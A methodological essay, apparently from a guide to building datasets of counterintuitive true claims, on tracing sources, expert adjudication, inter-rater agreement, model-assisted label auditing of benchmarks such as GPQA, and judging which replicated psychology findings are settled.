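Sutton's investigation also needed correcting, because he first concluded that Hamblin had invented the decimal error but later found versions from the 1970s. In *Spinach in Blunderland*, Mielewczik and Moll (2016) examined older German and French publications and suggest that the story arose from confusion between dried and fresh spinach. A 1912 textbook gave the iron content as 0.0045 percent in one analysis and 0.045 percent in another, without making clear that the first was for fresh leaves and the second for dried ones. Mielewczik and Moll consider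 a 1934 textbook, which pointed out a tenfold difference between published figures, the most likely origin. Their reconstruction is plausible, but they acknowledge that nobody can be certain how readers understood the early publications.

Mielewczik and Moll mention decimal errors in some textbooks that reprinted figures for spinach's iron content, so the claim that nobody ever misplaced a decimal point in them would still be too strong. A builder could certify the narrower claim that researchers who traced the famous story found no evidence for the original error.

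How much iron spinach contains is a separate claim, based on measurement. Sutton gives figures from the US Department of Agriculture of 6.43 milligrams in 180 grams of boiled spinach and 4.42 milligrams in a 170-gram hamburger patty. The spinach therefore contains more iron by weight, at about 3.6 milligrams per 100 grams against 2.6, which may surprise people who have heard the correction. The body can use only a fraction of the iron in spinach, so changing "contains" to "provides" would make the item misleading. Mielewczik and Moll cite 127 samples with between 2 and 27 milligrams per 100 grams of fresh leaves, so the item should name the department's tables and not generalise to all spinach.

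Copying can make a poorly supported number look like a scientific consensus. In *Scientific telephone*, Drotos, Larson and McMullin (2024) traced an estimate of how much of the Earth lichens cover to a single 1987 publication that was not peer-reviewed and gave no evidence for the figure. They found the estimate in 76 academic articles and 37 times in popular media. These repetitions are not separate confirmations, because they all derive from the same unsupported figure.

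Shared mistakes are a useful sign of copying. For example, both the BBC page and the Wikipedia entry misspelled the chemist Emil von Wolff's name as "Wolf". Sources working independently are less likely to make the same unusual spelling mistake than to find the same fact.

### Misread rules

One question in Humanity's Last Exam asks how long someone may use a single-dose ampule after puncturing it in a sterile environment. The stored answer is one hour, and the contributor's explanation cites USP 797, a United States Pharmacopeia standard for preparing sterile medicines. The standard is a primary source for a recorded claim, and a reviewer who checked only that it exists and includes a one-hour limit would probably have approved the answer.

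Reviewers at FutureHouse, whose audit found many disputed answers in the exam, instead concluded that the standard's one-hour limit covers single-dose vials but not ampules. An independent expert agreed that the correct answer is to use an ampule immediately. The distinction makes practical sense because a needle can pierce a vial's stopper, while a glass ampule has to be broken and then stays open. FutureHouse suspects that the mistake came from a presentation on the California pharmacy board's website that makes the limit easy to misinterpret.

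FutureHouse's conclusion is also an interpretation, so a builder should check the standard before replacing one answer with the other. The relevant passage includes the sentence with the time limit, the definitions of "vial" and "ampule", any exceptions, and the rule on opened ampules. The item should also name the edition of the standard, because a later revision could change the answer.

Units can cause similar mistakes. Leyvraz, Laillou and colleagues (2016), in *Retraction*, withdrew a paper on adding nutrients to food in Bangladesh because they had misread the standards for rice as milligrams per kilogram instead of milligrams per 100 grams. As a result, they calculated with a tenth of the recommended level. They republished the study with the error corrected. The original version would have passed the first two steps of the check, since it contained the calculation and the result. Comparing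 it with the standards, or looking for a retraction, would have revealed the error.

### Is Oxford older than the Aztec Empire?

The claim "Oxford University is older than the Aztec Empire" appears on many lists of surprising facts. It depends on when each was founded, but neither has a single, obvious founding date.

*Oxford University Is Older Than Aztec Civilization* quotes the university's own statement that "there is no clear date of foundation". There was some teaching at Oxford by 1096, and it grew quickly after 1167, when Henry II stopped English students from going to Paris to study. BestColleges' *How Old Is the University of Oxford?* gives 1248, when Henry III granted a royal charter, as the university's first verifiable date as an official institution. It also mentions a legend that Alfred the Great started the university in 872, but there is no real evidence for this.

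Smithsonian magazine's *The University of Oxford Is Older Than the Aztec Empire* uses 1325 as the starting date for the Aztecs, because they founded their capital, Tenochtitlán, that year. But founding a capital is not the same as forming an empire, and the fact-checking site Lenz cites History.com as dating the empire to 1428, when it took shape through an agreement called the Triple Alliance.

| Starting point for Oxford | Years before the founding of Tenochtitlán (1325) | Years before the Triple Alliance (1428) |
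|---|---|---|
| Teaching, by 1096 | 229 | 332 |
| Rapid growth, from 1167 | 158 | 261 |
| Royal charter, 1248 | 77 | 180 |

Oxford comes first in all six comparisons, so the claim is true under any of these definitions. But the gap ranges from 77 to 332 years, and people who repeat the claim often mix up the dates. Facts Day's *Oxford University is older than the Aztec Empire* dates the empire to 1428 but says Oxford was more than 300 years old when the Aztecs built Tenochtitlán. That figure fits the 1428 alliance but is about 70 years too high for the city. A summary in Lenz dates the University of Bologna to 1088 but places the earliest universities centuries after 1325. A dataset builder who relied on that summary could have rejected a true claim because of an arithmetic error.

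The verdict is no longer secure if the item refers to "the Aztecs" or "Aztec civilization" instead of the empire. The people who founded Tenochtitlán existed before the city did, and their language, religion and customs did not begin in 1325 or 1428. Someone could reasonably argue that their civilization was older than Oxford, so a detector that flagged the reworded claim might have picked up a real ambiguity.

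A better item would be "Teaching had begun at Oxford by 1096, more than 200 years before the Aztecs founded their capital, Tenochtitlán, in 1325." This keeps most of the surprise and doesn't require anyone to decide when a group of teachers became a university or when a city became an empire. If the dataset needs the word "university", the builder can instead use the charter of 1248, which is 77 years earlier than the founding of Tenochtitlán.

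The builder still has to check the dates in primary sources, because all of these web pages are secondary. The charter can settle its own date, which *Oxford University is Older than the Aztec Empire!* (Sherman, 2017) seems to contradict by giving 1249 for the official founding. For 1096, the builder needs the document that mentions teaching at Oxford, and for 1325, the Aztec or early colonial records from which historians derived the year. If those records are consistent with a range of years for the founding of Tenochtitlán, the item should give the date as "around 1325". This would not affect the comparison unless the range went back more than two centuries earlier.

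## What does expert adjudication add?

Someone has to judge whether a source supports the wording of a claim, and that person may misread the source, as the contributor who cited USP 797 for ampules apparently did. In expert adjudication, qualified people examine the evidence and resolve their disagreements under a fixed rule. This works well when one reviewer notices another's mistake, but much less well when all the reviewers make the same mistake, which is especially likely with surprising claims.

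### Ways to resolve disagreements

Medical researchers often use adjudication to label photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a study in Liberia, two optometrists graded the images without seeing the AI's results, the patient's history or each other's grades. A senior retina specialist decided the cases they disagreed on. *Cross-Camera External Validation for Artificial Intelligence Software in Diagnosis of Diabetic Retinopathy* used a majority vote of three ophthalmologists instead.

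If a claim can only be labelled true or false, a third judge's label always creates a majority when the first two disagree. Adjudication by a third judge with the same skill and information therefore gives the same result as a vote of three, but the third judge reads only the disputed claims. Adjudication improves on a vote only if the third judge is better qualified, as in Liberia, or sees the first two judges' reasons.

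Judges can also label the items separately and then discuss their disagreements until they reach a consensus. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, had two experts judge whether 222 short texts were consistent with their source documents. The experts agreed on 75.7 percent before discussion and 93.2 percent after it. Of the labels that changed, 69.3 percent went from "consistent" to "inconsistent", because one expert had found a discrepancy that the other had missed. Discussion lets a judge who finds a discrepancy show it to two others who missed it and would have outvoted that judge in a majority vote.

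In a discussion, people may defer to the most senior or most confident person. The Delphi method tries to prevent this with anonymous rounds. Each expert sends a judgement and reasons to a coordinator, who circulates a summary without names, and the experts then revise their answers. The process ends when agreement reaches a level set in advance or after a fixed number of rounds. Anonymity removes the pressure of rank, but experts may still move towards the majority view without new evidence.

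### Cohen's kappa

Researchers usually report how often judges agree, but some agreement happens by chance. If two judges label 100 claims and most look true to both of them, they would be expected to agree on many by chance.

| | Judge B: true | Judge B: false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge A: true** | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| **Judge A: false** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 claims. But if each had labelled 90 claims true at random, they would both have said "true" on about 81 claims (0.9 × 0.9) and both "false" on about 1 (0.1 × 0.1), so chance alone would produce 82 percent agreement. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the judges achieved:

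κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If the judges had each called half of the claims true and still agreed on 90 percent of them, chance agreement would be 50 percent and kappa would be 0.80.

Fleiss's kappa is a related measure that also works for more than two judges. Nahum and colleagues report that it rose from 0.486 to 0.851 after their experts discussed their disagreements. It was 0.074 for online crowd workers who labelled 400 texts, although they agreed 60.5 percent of the time. Kappa measured before discussion is more informative, because the discussion is meant to produce agreement.

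Kappa is calculated only from the judges' labels, so two judges who share a misconception can reach a kappa of 1 and be wrong about every claim the misconception affects. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software*, three specialists in Poland graded 320 patients and three graders in India graded another 438. Agreement within each group could have been high even if one group had been stricter than the other.

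### Shared mistakes

Suppose two judges are each wrong about a share p of the claims, and let ρ be the correlation between their mistakes. It is 0 if one judge's mistakes are no guide to the other's, and 1 if both are always wrong about the same claims. The share of claims that both get wrong is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two judges are each wrong on 10 percent of the claims and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 1 percent of the claims. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037, or 3.7 percent.

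| Two judges, each wrong on 10% of claims | Independent mistakes | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 1% | 3.7% |
| They disagree | 18% | 12.6% |
| Wrong labels if a perfect third judge settles the disagreements | 1% | 3.7% |
| Wrong labels if the third judge is wrong on 10% of the disagreements | 2.8% | 5.0% |
| Cohen's kappa, if half of the claims are true | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Even a perfect third judge can't correct the mistakes the first two judges share, because they agree on those claims and never send them on. The correlated judges also have the higher kappa, so a builder who chose between the two pairs by kappa would choose the pair whose agreed labels are less reliable.

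If half of the candidates are true and the builder accepts only claims that both judges call true, the label error rate is 1.2 percent with independent judges and 4.2 percent with the correlated ones. The builder can't estimate the correlation from the judges' labels alone and has to give the judges some claims whose truth is established by other means.

### The Monty Hall problem

In September 1990, Marilyn vos Savant answered a reader's puzzle in her *Parade* magazine column. A game show contestant chooses one of three doors, one hiding a car and the other two hiding goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and asks whether the contestant wants to switch to the remaining door. Vos Savant said the contestant should switch, because the remaining door has a 2/3 chance of hiding the car.

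*Behind Monty Hall's Doors* (Tierney, 1991) reports vos Savant's estimate that she received 10,000 letters, most of them disagreeing with her answer. Close to 1,000 of the critical letters came from people who signed with a PhD, many on the letterheads of mathematics and science departments. According to *hall of shame*, she replied that "math answers aren't determined by votes". The letters show that many trained people made the same mistake with great confidence, but not what share of mathematicians were wrong, since readers who agreed had less reason to write.

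A contestant who always switches doors wins two-thirds of the time. The first choice is right one time in three, and opening a losing door doesn't change that, because the host can always reveal a goat whether or not the choice was right. If the first choice was wrong, the host has to leave the car behind the other closed door, so switching wins. Robert Sachs, a mathematics professor, wrongly argued that opening a losing door raises the chance of each remaining door to 1/2.

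The proof persuaded few of vos Savant's critics. Chance's *Monty Hall and the ‘Leibniz Illusion’* describes how she printed a table of the possible outcomes and received even angrier letters. She then asked school classes to play the game with cups and a penny, repeating each strategy 200 times. As many as 50,000 students took part, and almost all the experiments confirmed that switching doubles the chance of winning. Many critics, including some academics, then changed their minds, but a substantial minority did not. Sachs was one of the few who wrote to admit the mistake.

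Vazsonyi (1999) recalls telling the puzzle in 1995 to Paul Erdős, one of the twentieth century's most famous mathematicians, who also rejected the answer as impossible. A decision tree, which sets out each choice and its consequences, didn't convince him. He reluctantly accepted the answer after a computer simulation of 100,000 games, but still couldn't see why switching helped. A few days later he telephoned to say that another mathematician had explained it. A dataset builder needs only to establish that a claim is true, which can be done before anyone has an intuitive explanation for it.

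A simulation gives stronger evidence when it has more rounds. Monty Hall, who hosted the show on which the puzzle is based, played the game with Tierney at his dining table. Sticking won four cars in ten rounds, and switching won eight in ten. Switching would win eight or more out of ten about 5 percent of the time even if the two remaining doors were equally likely to hide the car, so this was weak evidence. In 100,000 games, chance would rarely move the result by more than half a percentage point.

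Chance attributes the mistake to the belief that if only two possibilities remain, they must be equally likely. The psychologist Ruma Falk found this belief in people with and without statistical training. Because training doesn't remove it, asking more mathematicians for their first reaction would mostly have produced more of the same mistake.

A better objection from the critics would have been that the puzzle never says the host must open a door and offer a switch. *Monty Hall Dilemma Revisited* lists other unstated assumptions, such as that the car is equally likely to be behind each door. When Hall reread the column, he noticed that the host didn't have to offer a switch. He then won the next eight rounds by offering one only when the contestant had already chosen the car. Vos Savant admitted the ambiguity but said her academic critics hadn't raised it.

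A builder could certify this version: "If the car is placed at random, and the host must always open an unchosen door with a goat and offer a switch, always switching wins two-thirds of the time." The claim is still surprising, and a reviewer can now check it without guessing the host's motives.

### Rules for the reviewers

Reviewers should judge a claim by its evidence, not by how much it surprises them. The review form can include a field for the step where the proof fails, if the claim is provable, or for the passage that contradicts its wording, if the claim is recorded. A reviewer who finds the answer ridiculous but can't identify a fault has no grounds for marking it false.

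Claims generalised from samples need a slightly different approach, because experts' surprise at a finding is some evidence against it. The builder can use that evidence once, when estimating before the check how likely the claim is to be true. If reviewers also mark the study down because they dislike its conclusion, the same doubt is counted twice.

The specialists should know the exact subject of the claim, because a general qualification may not be enough. Persi Diaconis and Martin Gardner, who had both written about versions of the Monty Hall problem, noticed the missing rule in vos Savant's wording. But Diaconis told Tierney that his first reaction to similar problems had been wrong time after time, so specialists need to see the proof or source as well as the claim.

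Each reviewer should write down a verdict and reasons before any discussion. The dataset builder can then measure how often reviewers agree independently, and can distinguish between objections that would look the same if the form recorded only "false". In the Monty Hall problem, for example, a reviewer who writes "both doors have a probability of 1/2" has made a mistake, while one who writes "the host may not have to offer a switch" has found an ambiguity.

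The builder should also hide the detector's output from reviewers. Reviewers who know that a detector flagged a claim may look harder for faults in it, and the labels will then partly reflect the detector they are supposed to test. The graders in the Liberian and Polish-Indian studies did not see the AI's output. Nahum and colleagues hid both the original labels and the models' labels from their experts, which was particularly important because the experts were two of the paper's authors.

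Reviewers also need the option "cannot determine". Suppose a reviewer recognises 80 of 100 false claims and can't decide about the other 20. If the form offers only "true" and "false", the reviewer has to guess, and about 10 false claims will enter the dataset. If the reviewer can abstain and the builder accepts only claims marked true, none of the false claims will. The builder will lose some true claims too, but this is usually worth it.

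### How experts validated GPQA

GPQA, introduced in 2023, is a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts who held or were pursuing doctorates in the relevant fields chose the stored answer 65 percent of the time, or 74 percent after discounting mistakes identified in retrospect. Skilled people from outside the field chose it 34 percent of the time, even though they spent more than half an hour per question on average and could use the web freely. Guessing among the four options would give 25 percent.

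GPQA Diamond, the best-known subset, contains 198 questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts answered wrongly. Requiring both experts to match the stored answer is a form of independent double labelling, and how strongly it supports that answer depends on how experts make mistakes. Suppose an expert finds the true answer 65 percent of the time. If the stored answer is right, both experts will match it about 42 percent of the time (0.65²). If it is wrong, and expert mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, both will match it only 1.4 percent of the time (0.117²). Passing the check then multiplies the odds that the stored answer is right by about 31.

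The evidence is much weaker if the author made a mistake that other experts also tend to make. If every mistaken expert chooses the author's wrong option, both experts will match a wrong stored answer about 12 percent of the time (0.35²), and passing the check multiplies the odds that the stored answer is correct by only 3.4. If 10 percent of the stored answers were wrong before the check, the error rate afterward would be about 0.4 percent in the first case and 3 percent in the second. The check is therefore weakest on questions where intuition misleads experts, which are the questions a builder of a counterintuitive dataset wants.

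The second condition shows that the questions are hard, but not that they are counterintuitive. Non-experts who are guessing will score close to 25 percent. On a question like the Monty Hall problem, most people choose the same wrong answer, so scores fall well below chance. A dataset builder who wants to show that a question is counterintuitive should look for below-chance scores and ask people how confident they are.

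### Models that look for wrong labels

Experts are expensive, so researchers have tried using language models to select which labels the experts should examine. Nahum and colleagues took 160 examples from each of four datasets whose labels mark whether a text is consistent with its source. They averaged the verdicts of four models, each given four versions of the instructions. The combined verdict contradicted 182 of the 640 original labels, and the experts decided that 84 of these, fewer than half, were wrong. But when the models were more than 95 percent confident, over two-thirds of the labels they contradicted were wrong.

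The corrections changed how the nine models tested ranked by ROC AUC, the chance that a model rates a random consistent text above a random inconsistent one. GPT-4 rose from third place to first as its score increased from 0.81 to 0.93. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model trained on examples from the same datasets, fell from second to eighth as its score dropped from 0.84 to 0.80.

As with the new ranking on ClearFacts, some of this change probably comes from how labels were chosen for rechecking, because GPT-4 was one of the four models used to choose them. The experts did not check the other 458 labels. DeBERTa-v3 may also have learned the original annotators' habits from its training examples, which would have helped its score only while their labels counted as correct.

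Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for suspect labels in a different way. Item response theory, which comes from the design of exams for people, estimates the ability of the test-takers and the properties of the questions together. In the version they used, the probability that a model with ability θ gives the stored answer is

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

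Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the curve bends. The weakest models match the stored answer with probability c and the strongest with probability d. Stronger models should match the stored answer more often on a sound question, and less often if that answer is wrong. Land and Bikel therefore fitted each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and flagged the question if the curve with d = 0 fitted the models' answers better.

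They applied this to the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks with 20,986 items. Among the 200 items with the strongest signal, 95 percent had a wrong label, excluding items where either answer was acceptable. Counting how many of the ten strongest models rejected the label did nearly as well, at 91.5 percent.

The 95 percent is based on GPT-5.4's classifications, not expert judgment. GPT-5.4 was given other models' arguments for and against the labels and classified which were wrong. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking of suspect items, but Land and Bikel acknowledge that the remaining models may share its biases.

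For GPQA Diamond, Land and Bikel assumed that every stored answer was right, because judging the answers would have required specialists. Their method still flagged six of the 165 questions they used. On these six, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger ones converged on a plausible option other than the stored answer. One question is about which genomics pitfalls are the most common sources of errors that are difficult to spot. The stored answer names two pitfalls, and the leading alternative adds a third. The models' answers can't show whether the label is wrong or the models share a mistake, so Land and Bikel treat the flagged items as candidates for review, not as corrections.

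This method works particularly badly for counterintuitive truths because it assumes that more capable models are more likely to choose the right answer. If more capable models have learned a popular misconception more thoroughly, as the larger models tested on TruthfulQA in 2021 seem to have done, the method will flag the true answer as a label error.

### When the checker shares the detector's judgement

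Checking labels with a model is circular if the model judges plausibility the same way the detector does. It will flag true claims that sound false and accept false claims that sound true. The detector makes the same mistakes, so the check can hide them.

Suppose 1,000 claims are labelled true, but 50 of them are false. A detector flags 30 of the false claims and 190 of the 950 true ones, a false-positive rate of 20 percent. A checking model with the same judgement flags the same 220 claims.

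| What the builder does | Claims left | False claims left | Measured false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 50 | 22% |
| Deletes every flagged claim | 780 | 20 | 0% |
| Has experts review the flagged claims and deletes the false ones | 970 | 20 | 19.6% |

Deleting every flagged claim makes the labels more accurate, but it makes the test useless because it removes every true claim the detector would get wrong. If experts review the flagged claims instead and make no mistakes, the measured rate is close to the true 20 percent. Both models classed the 20 remaining false claims as plausible, and nobody has examined them. The only way to find out how common such errors are is to review a random sample of the unflagged claims. Mixing that sample with the flagged claims also keeps the experts from knowing which claims the model flagged.

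*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compared an algorithm with the 13 people who grade images for a national screening programme. For images that specialists had not adjudicated, the researchers treated the grade on which the algorithm and the human grader agreed as correct. If both had made the same mistake, both were scored as correct.

A checking model from another developer helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first model. Land and Bikel excluded models whose patterns of right and wrong answers were nearly the same, but the most similar remaining pair still had a correlation of 0.78. If two judges with that correlation each misjudge about 10 percent of claims, both will be wrong on the same 8 percent or so.

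The checking model's instructions can reduce the overlap. If they ask whether a claim is true, the model may rely on how plausible it sounds. A builder can instead supply the source passage, ask which words support or contradict each part of the claim, and have a person verify the quotation. For provable claims, a program can do the check without judging plausibility, as when a simulation of the Monty Hall game counts wins.

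## Which empirical findings are settled enough to include?

Expert review alone can't settle a claim that generalises from samples. A dataset builder also has to find out who has tested the claim again, how closely they followed the original method, and what they found.

### Kinds of further evidence

A direct replication repeats the original method as closely as possible with new participants, while a conceptual replication tests the same hypothesis with a different method. Suppose a study reports that cheerful music makes people leave bigger tips. A direct replication would play the same music in a similar restaurant, and a conceptual one might show people a cheerful film instead. If the film has no effect, researchers can blame the film rather than the hypothesis, so a failed direct replication is stronger evidence that the original result was a fluke. A successful conceptual replication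 is stronger evidence for the general claim, because it shows the effect doesn't depend on one procedure.

Many psychology papers include several experiments on the same effect, but these internal repeats do not seem to make the effect more likely to replicate independently. Kunert (2016), in *Internal conceptual replications do not increase independent replication success*, tested this using the Open Science Collaboration's 100 replications. Of 42 effects already repeated in the original paper, mostly with conceptual replications, 12 (29 percent) held up when other researchers tested them, compared with 22 of 54 effects (41 percent) without such a repeat. The data were almost nine times as likely if internal repeats make no difference as if they improve the odds.

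The two groups also differ by field, since most of the repeated effects came from social psychology, where fewer findings replicate. In cognitive psychology alone, 7 of 13 and 14 of 29 effects replicated, but these samples are too small to settle the question. Kunert suspects that some researchers collect data until a result becomes significant, or leave out experiments that didn't work, and that they can do this for five experiments as easily as for one. A builder should therefore count a paper with five experiments as one source.

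In a preregistered multi-laboratory study, researchers publish their hypothesis, sample size and analysis before they collect any data, so they can't stop collecting data at a convenient moment or pick the most flattering analysis without others noticing. Many laboratories then follow the same plan, and their results also show whether the effect varies from place to place.

A meta-analysis pools existing studies and gives more weight to the precise ones, but its result is biased if journals published a biased selection of studies. In a study of 100 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.20 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.10 and journals print only significant positive results, every published estimate from studies of that size is at least about double the true value, and so is the average a meta-analysis computes from them. Statisticians try to correct for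 this by estimating which results are missing, for example from a tendency for small studies to report larger effects than large ones.

Corrections for publication bias in meta-analyses don't seem to work very well. Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020) compared 15 meta-analyses with preregistered multi-laboratory replications of the same effects. On average, the effect sizes in the meta-analyses were almost three times as large, and three correction methods made little difference. When the two kinds of evidence conflict, a dataset builder should usually trust the multi-laboratory study.

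A large original sample alone is weak evidence that a finding will replicate. In *Challenging the N-Heuristic*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined 307 psychological effects that researchers had tried to replicate. Original sample size had almost no correlation with replication success (−0.02), while original effect size had a modest correlation (0.21). Researchers had tended to use larger samples to study smaller effects, which cancelled the advantage of a larger sample. Once Li and colleagues accounted for effect size, larger samples did predict success.

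### Looking up a finding

Replications are scattered across journals and online archives, and many are never published in a journal. FORRT, the Framework for Open and Reproducible Research Training, collects them in a free library called FLoRA, which has a search page called the Replication Atlas. FLoRA succeeds the FORRT Replication Database, which holds over 1,000 replication findings with their statistics. FLoRA omits the statistics so that it can grow faster and cover more fields.

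In 2026 the atlas lists 4,406 original findings, which FORRT's *Browse by replication outcome* divides as follows:

| Recorded outcome | Original findings |
|---|---|
| Successful replications | 979 |
| Failed replications | 770 |
| Mixed outcomes | 586 |
| Replications with no recorded outcome | 96 |
| No replication on record | 1,975 |

The last row presumably contains findings that researchers have only reproduced, meaning they reanalysed the original data without collecting more. Of the findings with a clear outcome, 56 percent replicated, but this is not an estimate of how often research replicates in general, because researchers choose what to repeat and the library's coverage is uneven.

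It is best to search the atlas by DOI, the permanent identifier of a published paper, because a search by name can return the wrong study. In *Did you know this study was replicated?*, Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler describe how Röseler saw a television programme about Elizabeth Loftus's research on memories of events that never happened, typed "Loftus" into the atlas and was relieved to find two successful replications, from 1978 and 1995. But the best-known study of that kind, in which people came to remember getting lost in a shopping mall as children, appeared in 1995. If the programme featured that study, the 1978 replication must have tested an earlier one.

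A record links to each replication and includes the passage from which the outcome was taken. For example, FORRT's *Has this study been replicated?* lists one replication of a 1987 study of the name letter effect, people's tendency to prefer letters from their own names. The replication is from 2020 and is marked as successful. The builder should open it and check how closely it followed the original, how many people took part, and whether it tested the same claim that appears in the dataset.

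Two people check that each entry in the FORRT Replication Database matches the replication report, and a project leader settles their disagreements. They don't assess the quality of the replication. FORRT describes the outcome labels as only "a starting point". According to Röseler, Wallrich and Azevedo (2026), in *Keeping track of replications and reproductions with the FORRT Replication Database*, the replicability of over 95 percent of psychological research is unknown, so most searches in psychology will find nothing and leave the claim as uncertain as before.

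### Successful by which criterion?

The label "successful" follows the replicators' own account, and replicators use different criteria. SCORE compared thirteen of these criteria. Suppose an original study of 50 people found a correlation of 0.5, and a replication with 1,000 people found 0.1. The replication succeeds by the usual criterion, because its result is significant and in the same direction, and it also succeeds if we pool the two studies. But the replication's 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.16, far below the original 0.5, so it fails any criterion that requires the two estimates to agree.

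Criteria based on agreement with the original estimate can favor a small replication over a larger one that found a closer result. FORRT's *Different criteria for replication success* gives a hypothetical example of two replications of an original correlation of 0.5. One has 50 people and finds 0.3, and the other has 500 people and finds 0.4. The smaller study counts as a success because its confidence interval is wide enough to include 0.5, while the larger one counts as a failure even though its estimate is closer.

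When a finding has been replicated, the dataset builder should record the details, such as "direct replication, 500 participants, significant in the original direction, effect smaller than first reported". This entry supports a claim that states only the direction of the effect, but not one that repeats the original figure.

A claim that gives only the direction of an effect may still be too weak to be useful. *Replicability* (2025) argues that stating that an effect isn't zero has no scientific value, and that a claim should assert an effect large enough to matter. This standard is demanding for a dataset, which needs true statements more than important ones. But readers usually take "improves memory" to mean a noticeable improvement, so a builder who knows that the effect is tiny should add "slightly".

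### An effect that survived and one that failed

People's estimates move towards a number they have just read, even when it is a poor guide to the answer. Psychologists call this anchoring. In the first Many Labs project (Klein and colleagues, 2014), researchers tested it and other effects in 36 samples with 6,344 participants. They told some participants that the distance from San Francisco to New York is more than 1,500 miles, and others that it is less than 6,000 miles. Both statements are true but give little help in estimating the distance, yet the people who saw 6,000 gave much higher estimates. The same happened with three other questions, and all four effects were larger than in the original study.

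The other effect comes from Strack, Martin and Stepper (1988), who asked people to rate cartoons while holding a pen either between their teeth, which forces something like a smile, or between their lips, which prevents one. People with the pen between their teeth rated the cartoons funnier by 0.82 points on a ten-point scale. In 2016 a team led by Eric-Jan Wagenmakers published a preregistered replication from 17 laboratories. The average difference was 0.03 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.11 to 0.16, which rules out anything close to the original effect under the conditions the team tested.

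Strack objected that the replicators had filmed their participants, which might have made them self-conscious and weakened the effect. This objection appeals to a hidden moderator, a difference between two studies that changes the result. FORRT's *Discussion* of replication results points out that such differences can matter, but that anyone could use the same argument to dismiss any study, including the original.

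Coles and colleagues (2022) found support for another form of the smiling hypothesis. Their study, designed by both supporters and critics, had 3,878 participants in 19 countries. People who copied a smiling face or moved their facial muscles into a smile felt somewhat happier, but the evidence that holding a pen in the mouth has this effect was inconclusive.

| Wording | What the evidence supports |
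|---|---|
| People who read that a distance is under 6,000 miles tend to estimate it as longer than people who read that it is over 1,500 miles | Certify, naming the route and the kind of participants |
| Any number a person happens to see shifts their estimates | Leave out, because the project tested numbers given as facts about the answer |
| Holding a pen between your teeth makes cartoons funnier | Leave out |
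| In a replication by 17 laboratories, holding a pen between the teeth made cartoons almost no funnier on average | Certify as a report of that study |
| Posing a smile can make people feel slightly happier | A candidate for expert review |
| Smiling relieves depression | Leave out, because it concerns different people and a different outcome |

The breadth of a claim also determines which failed replications count against it. A sound study that finds no effect in Japan is evidence against a claim about everyone, even if the original participants were American, but not against a claim about American students only. Naming the population makes the item safer but less impressive.

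### Contested and revisable claims

Experts can still disagree about what a result means after it has been replicated. In 2023 Murphy and colleagues repeated the shopping mall study with 123 participants and judged that 35 percent of them reported a false memory of getting lost, compared with 25 percent in the original. Andrews and Brewin then re-examined the participants' accounts and questioned whether many of these memories were false, since some people could have been describing a real occasion. The broad claim that researchers implanted false memories in a third of the participants is therefore contested.

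Experts don't dispute a revisable claim, but new evidence or a changed definition could plausibly overturn it. For years, people liked to cite the surprising fact that no millipede has a thousand legs, despite the name. Then Marek and colleagues (2021), in *The first true millipede*, described an Australian species with up to 1,306. Nobody had been disputing the earlier claim, so a survey of experts in 2020 would have found near-perfect agreement.

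Rewording can't settle a dispute among experts, but it can sometimes narrow the claim to the part they agree on. If new findings could overturn a claim, adding a date is often enough. For example, "By 2020, nobody had described a millipede with a thousand legs" is still true, whatever has been discovered since.

### Does near-total agreement mark a claim as lasting?

In *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022), the philosopher Peter Vickers argues that a claim is safe from being overturned if at least about 95 percent of the relevant scientists are willing to state it as a fact, and if their community is large, international and diverse. Scientists like to prove each other wrong, so when thousands of them with different training and interests agree on a claim, the evidence has probably overcome every serious objection.

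Continental drift is probably not a counterexample to Vickers's test. Most American geologists wrongly rejected the idea in the 1920s, but opinion elsewhere was more divided, and Alexander du Toit in South Africa and Arthur Holmes in Britain defended it. A global survey would probably have shown that the claim was contested, so a dataset builder applying the test would have left out both "the continents move" and "the continents don't move".

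In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), Larry Laudan listed theories that had been successful but that scientists later abandoned, including the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric and the theory that light travels through a substance called the ether. If so many successful theories turned out to be false, a theory's success today is weak evidence that it is true.

One reply is that the parts responsible for a theory's success often survived. Augustin Fresnel derived equations for how much light a surface reflects while assuming an ether, and physicists still use the equations without it. Similarly, the observation that light bends when it enters water has outlasted several explanations. This reply supports certifying equations or measurements, but not whole theories.

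Vickers can also reply that Laudan's examples didn't meet his two conditions. Many date from before science had a large international community, and some had prominent critics. The ether is the hardest case, because James Clerk Maxwell wrote in the 1870s that there could be "no doubt" that a material substance fills space, and most physicists agreed. But physicists were few then and mostly European, and Vickers considers fundamental physics unusually vulnerable to this kind of mistake. The reply is reasonable, but it makes it hard to say what would refute the proposal. Nobody surveyed Victorian physicists, so a defender can always say that an awkward historical case fell short of 95 percent agreement or that the community was too narrow.

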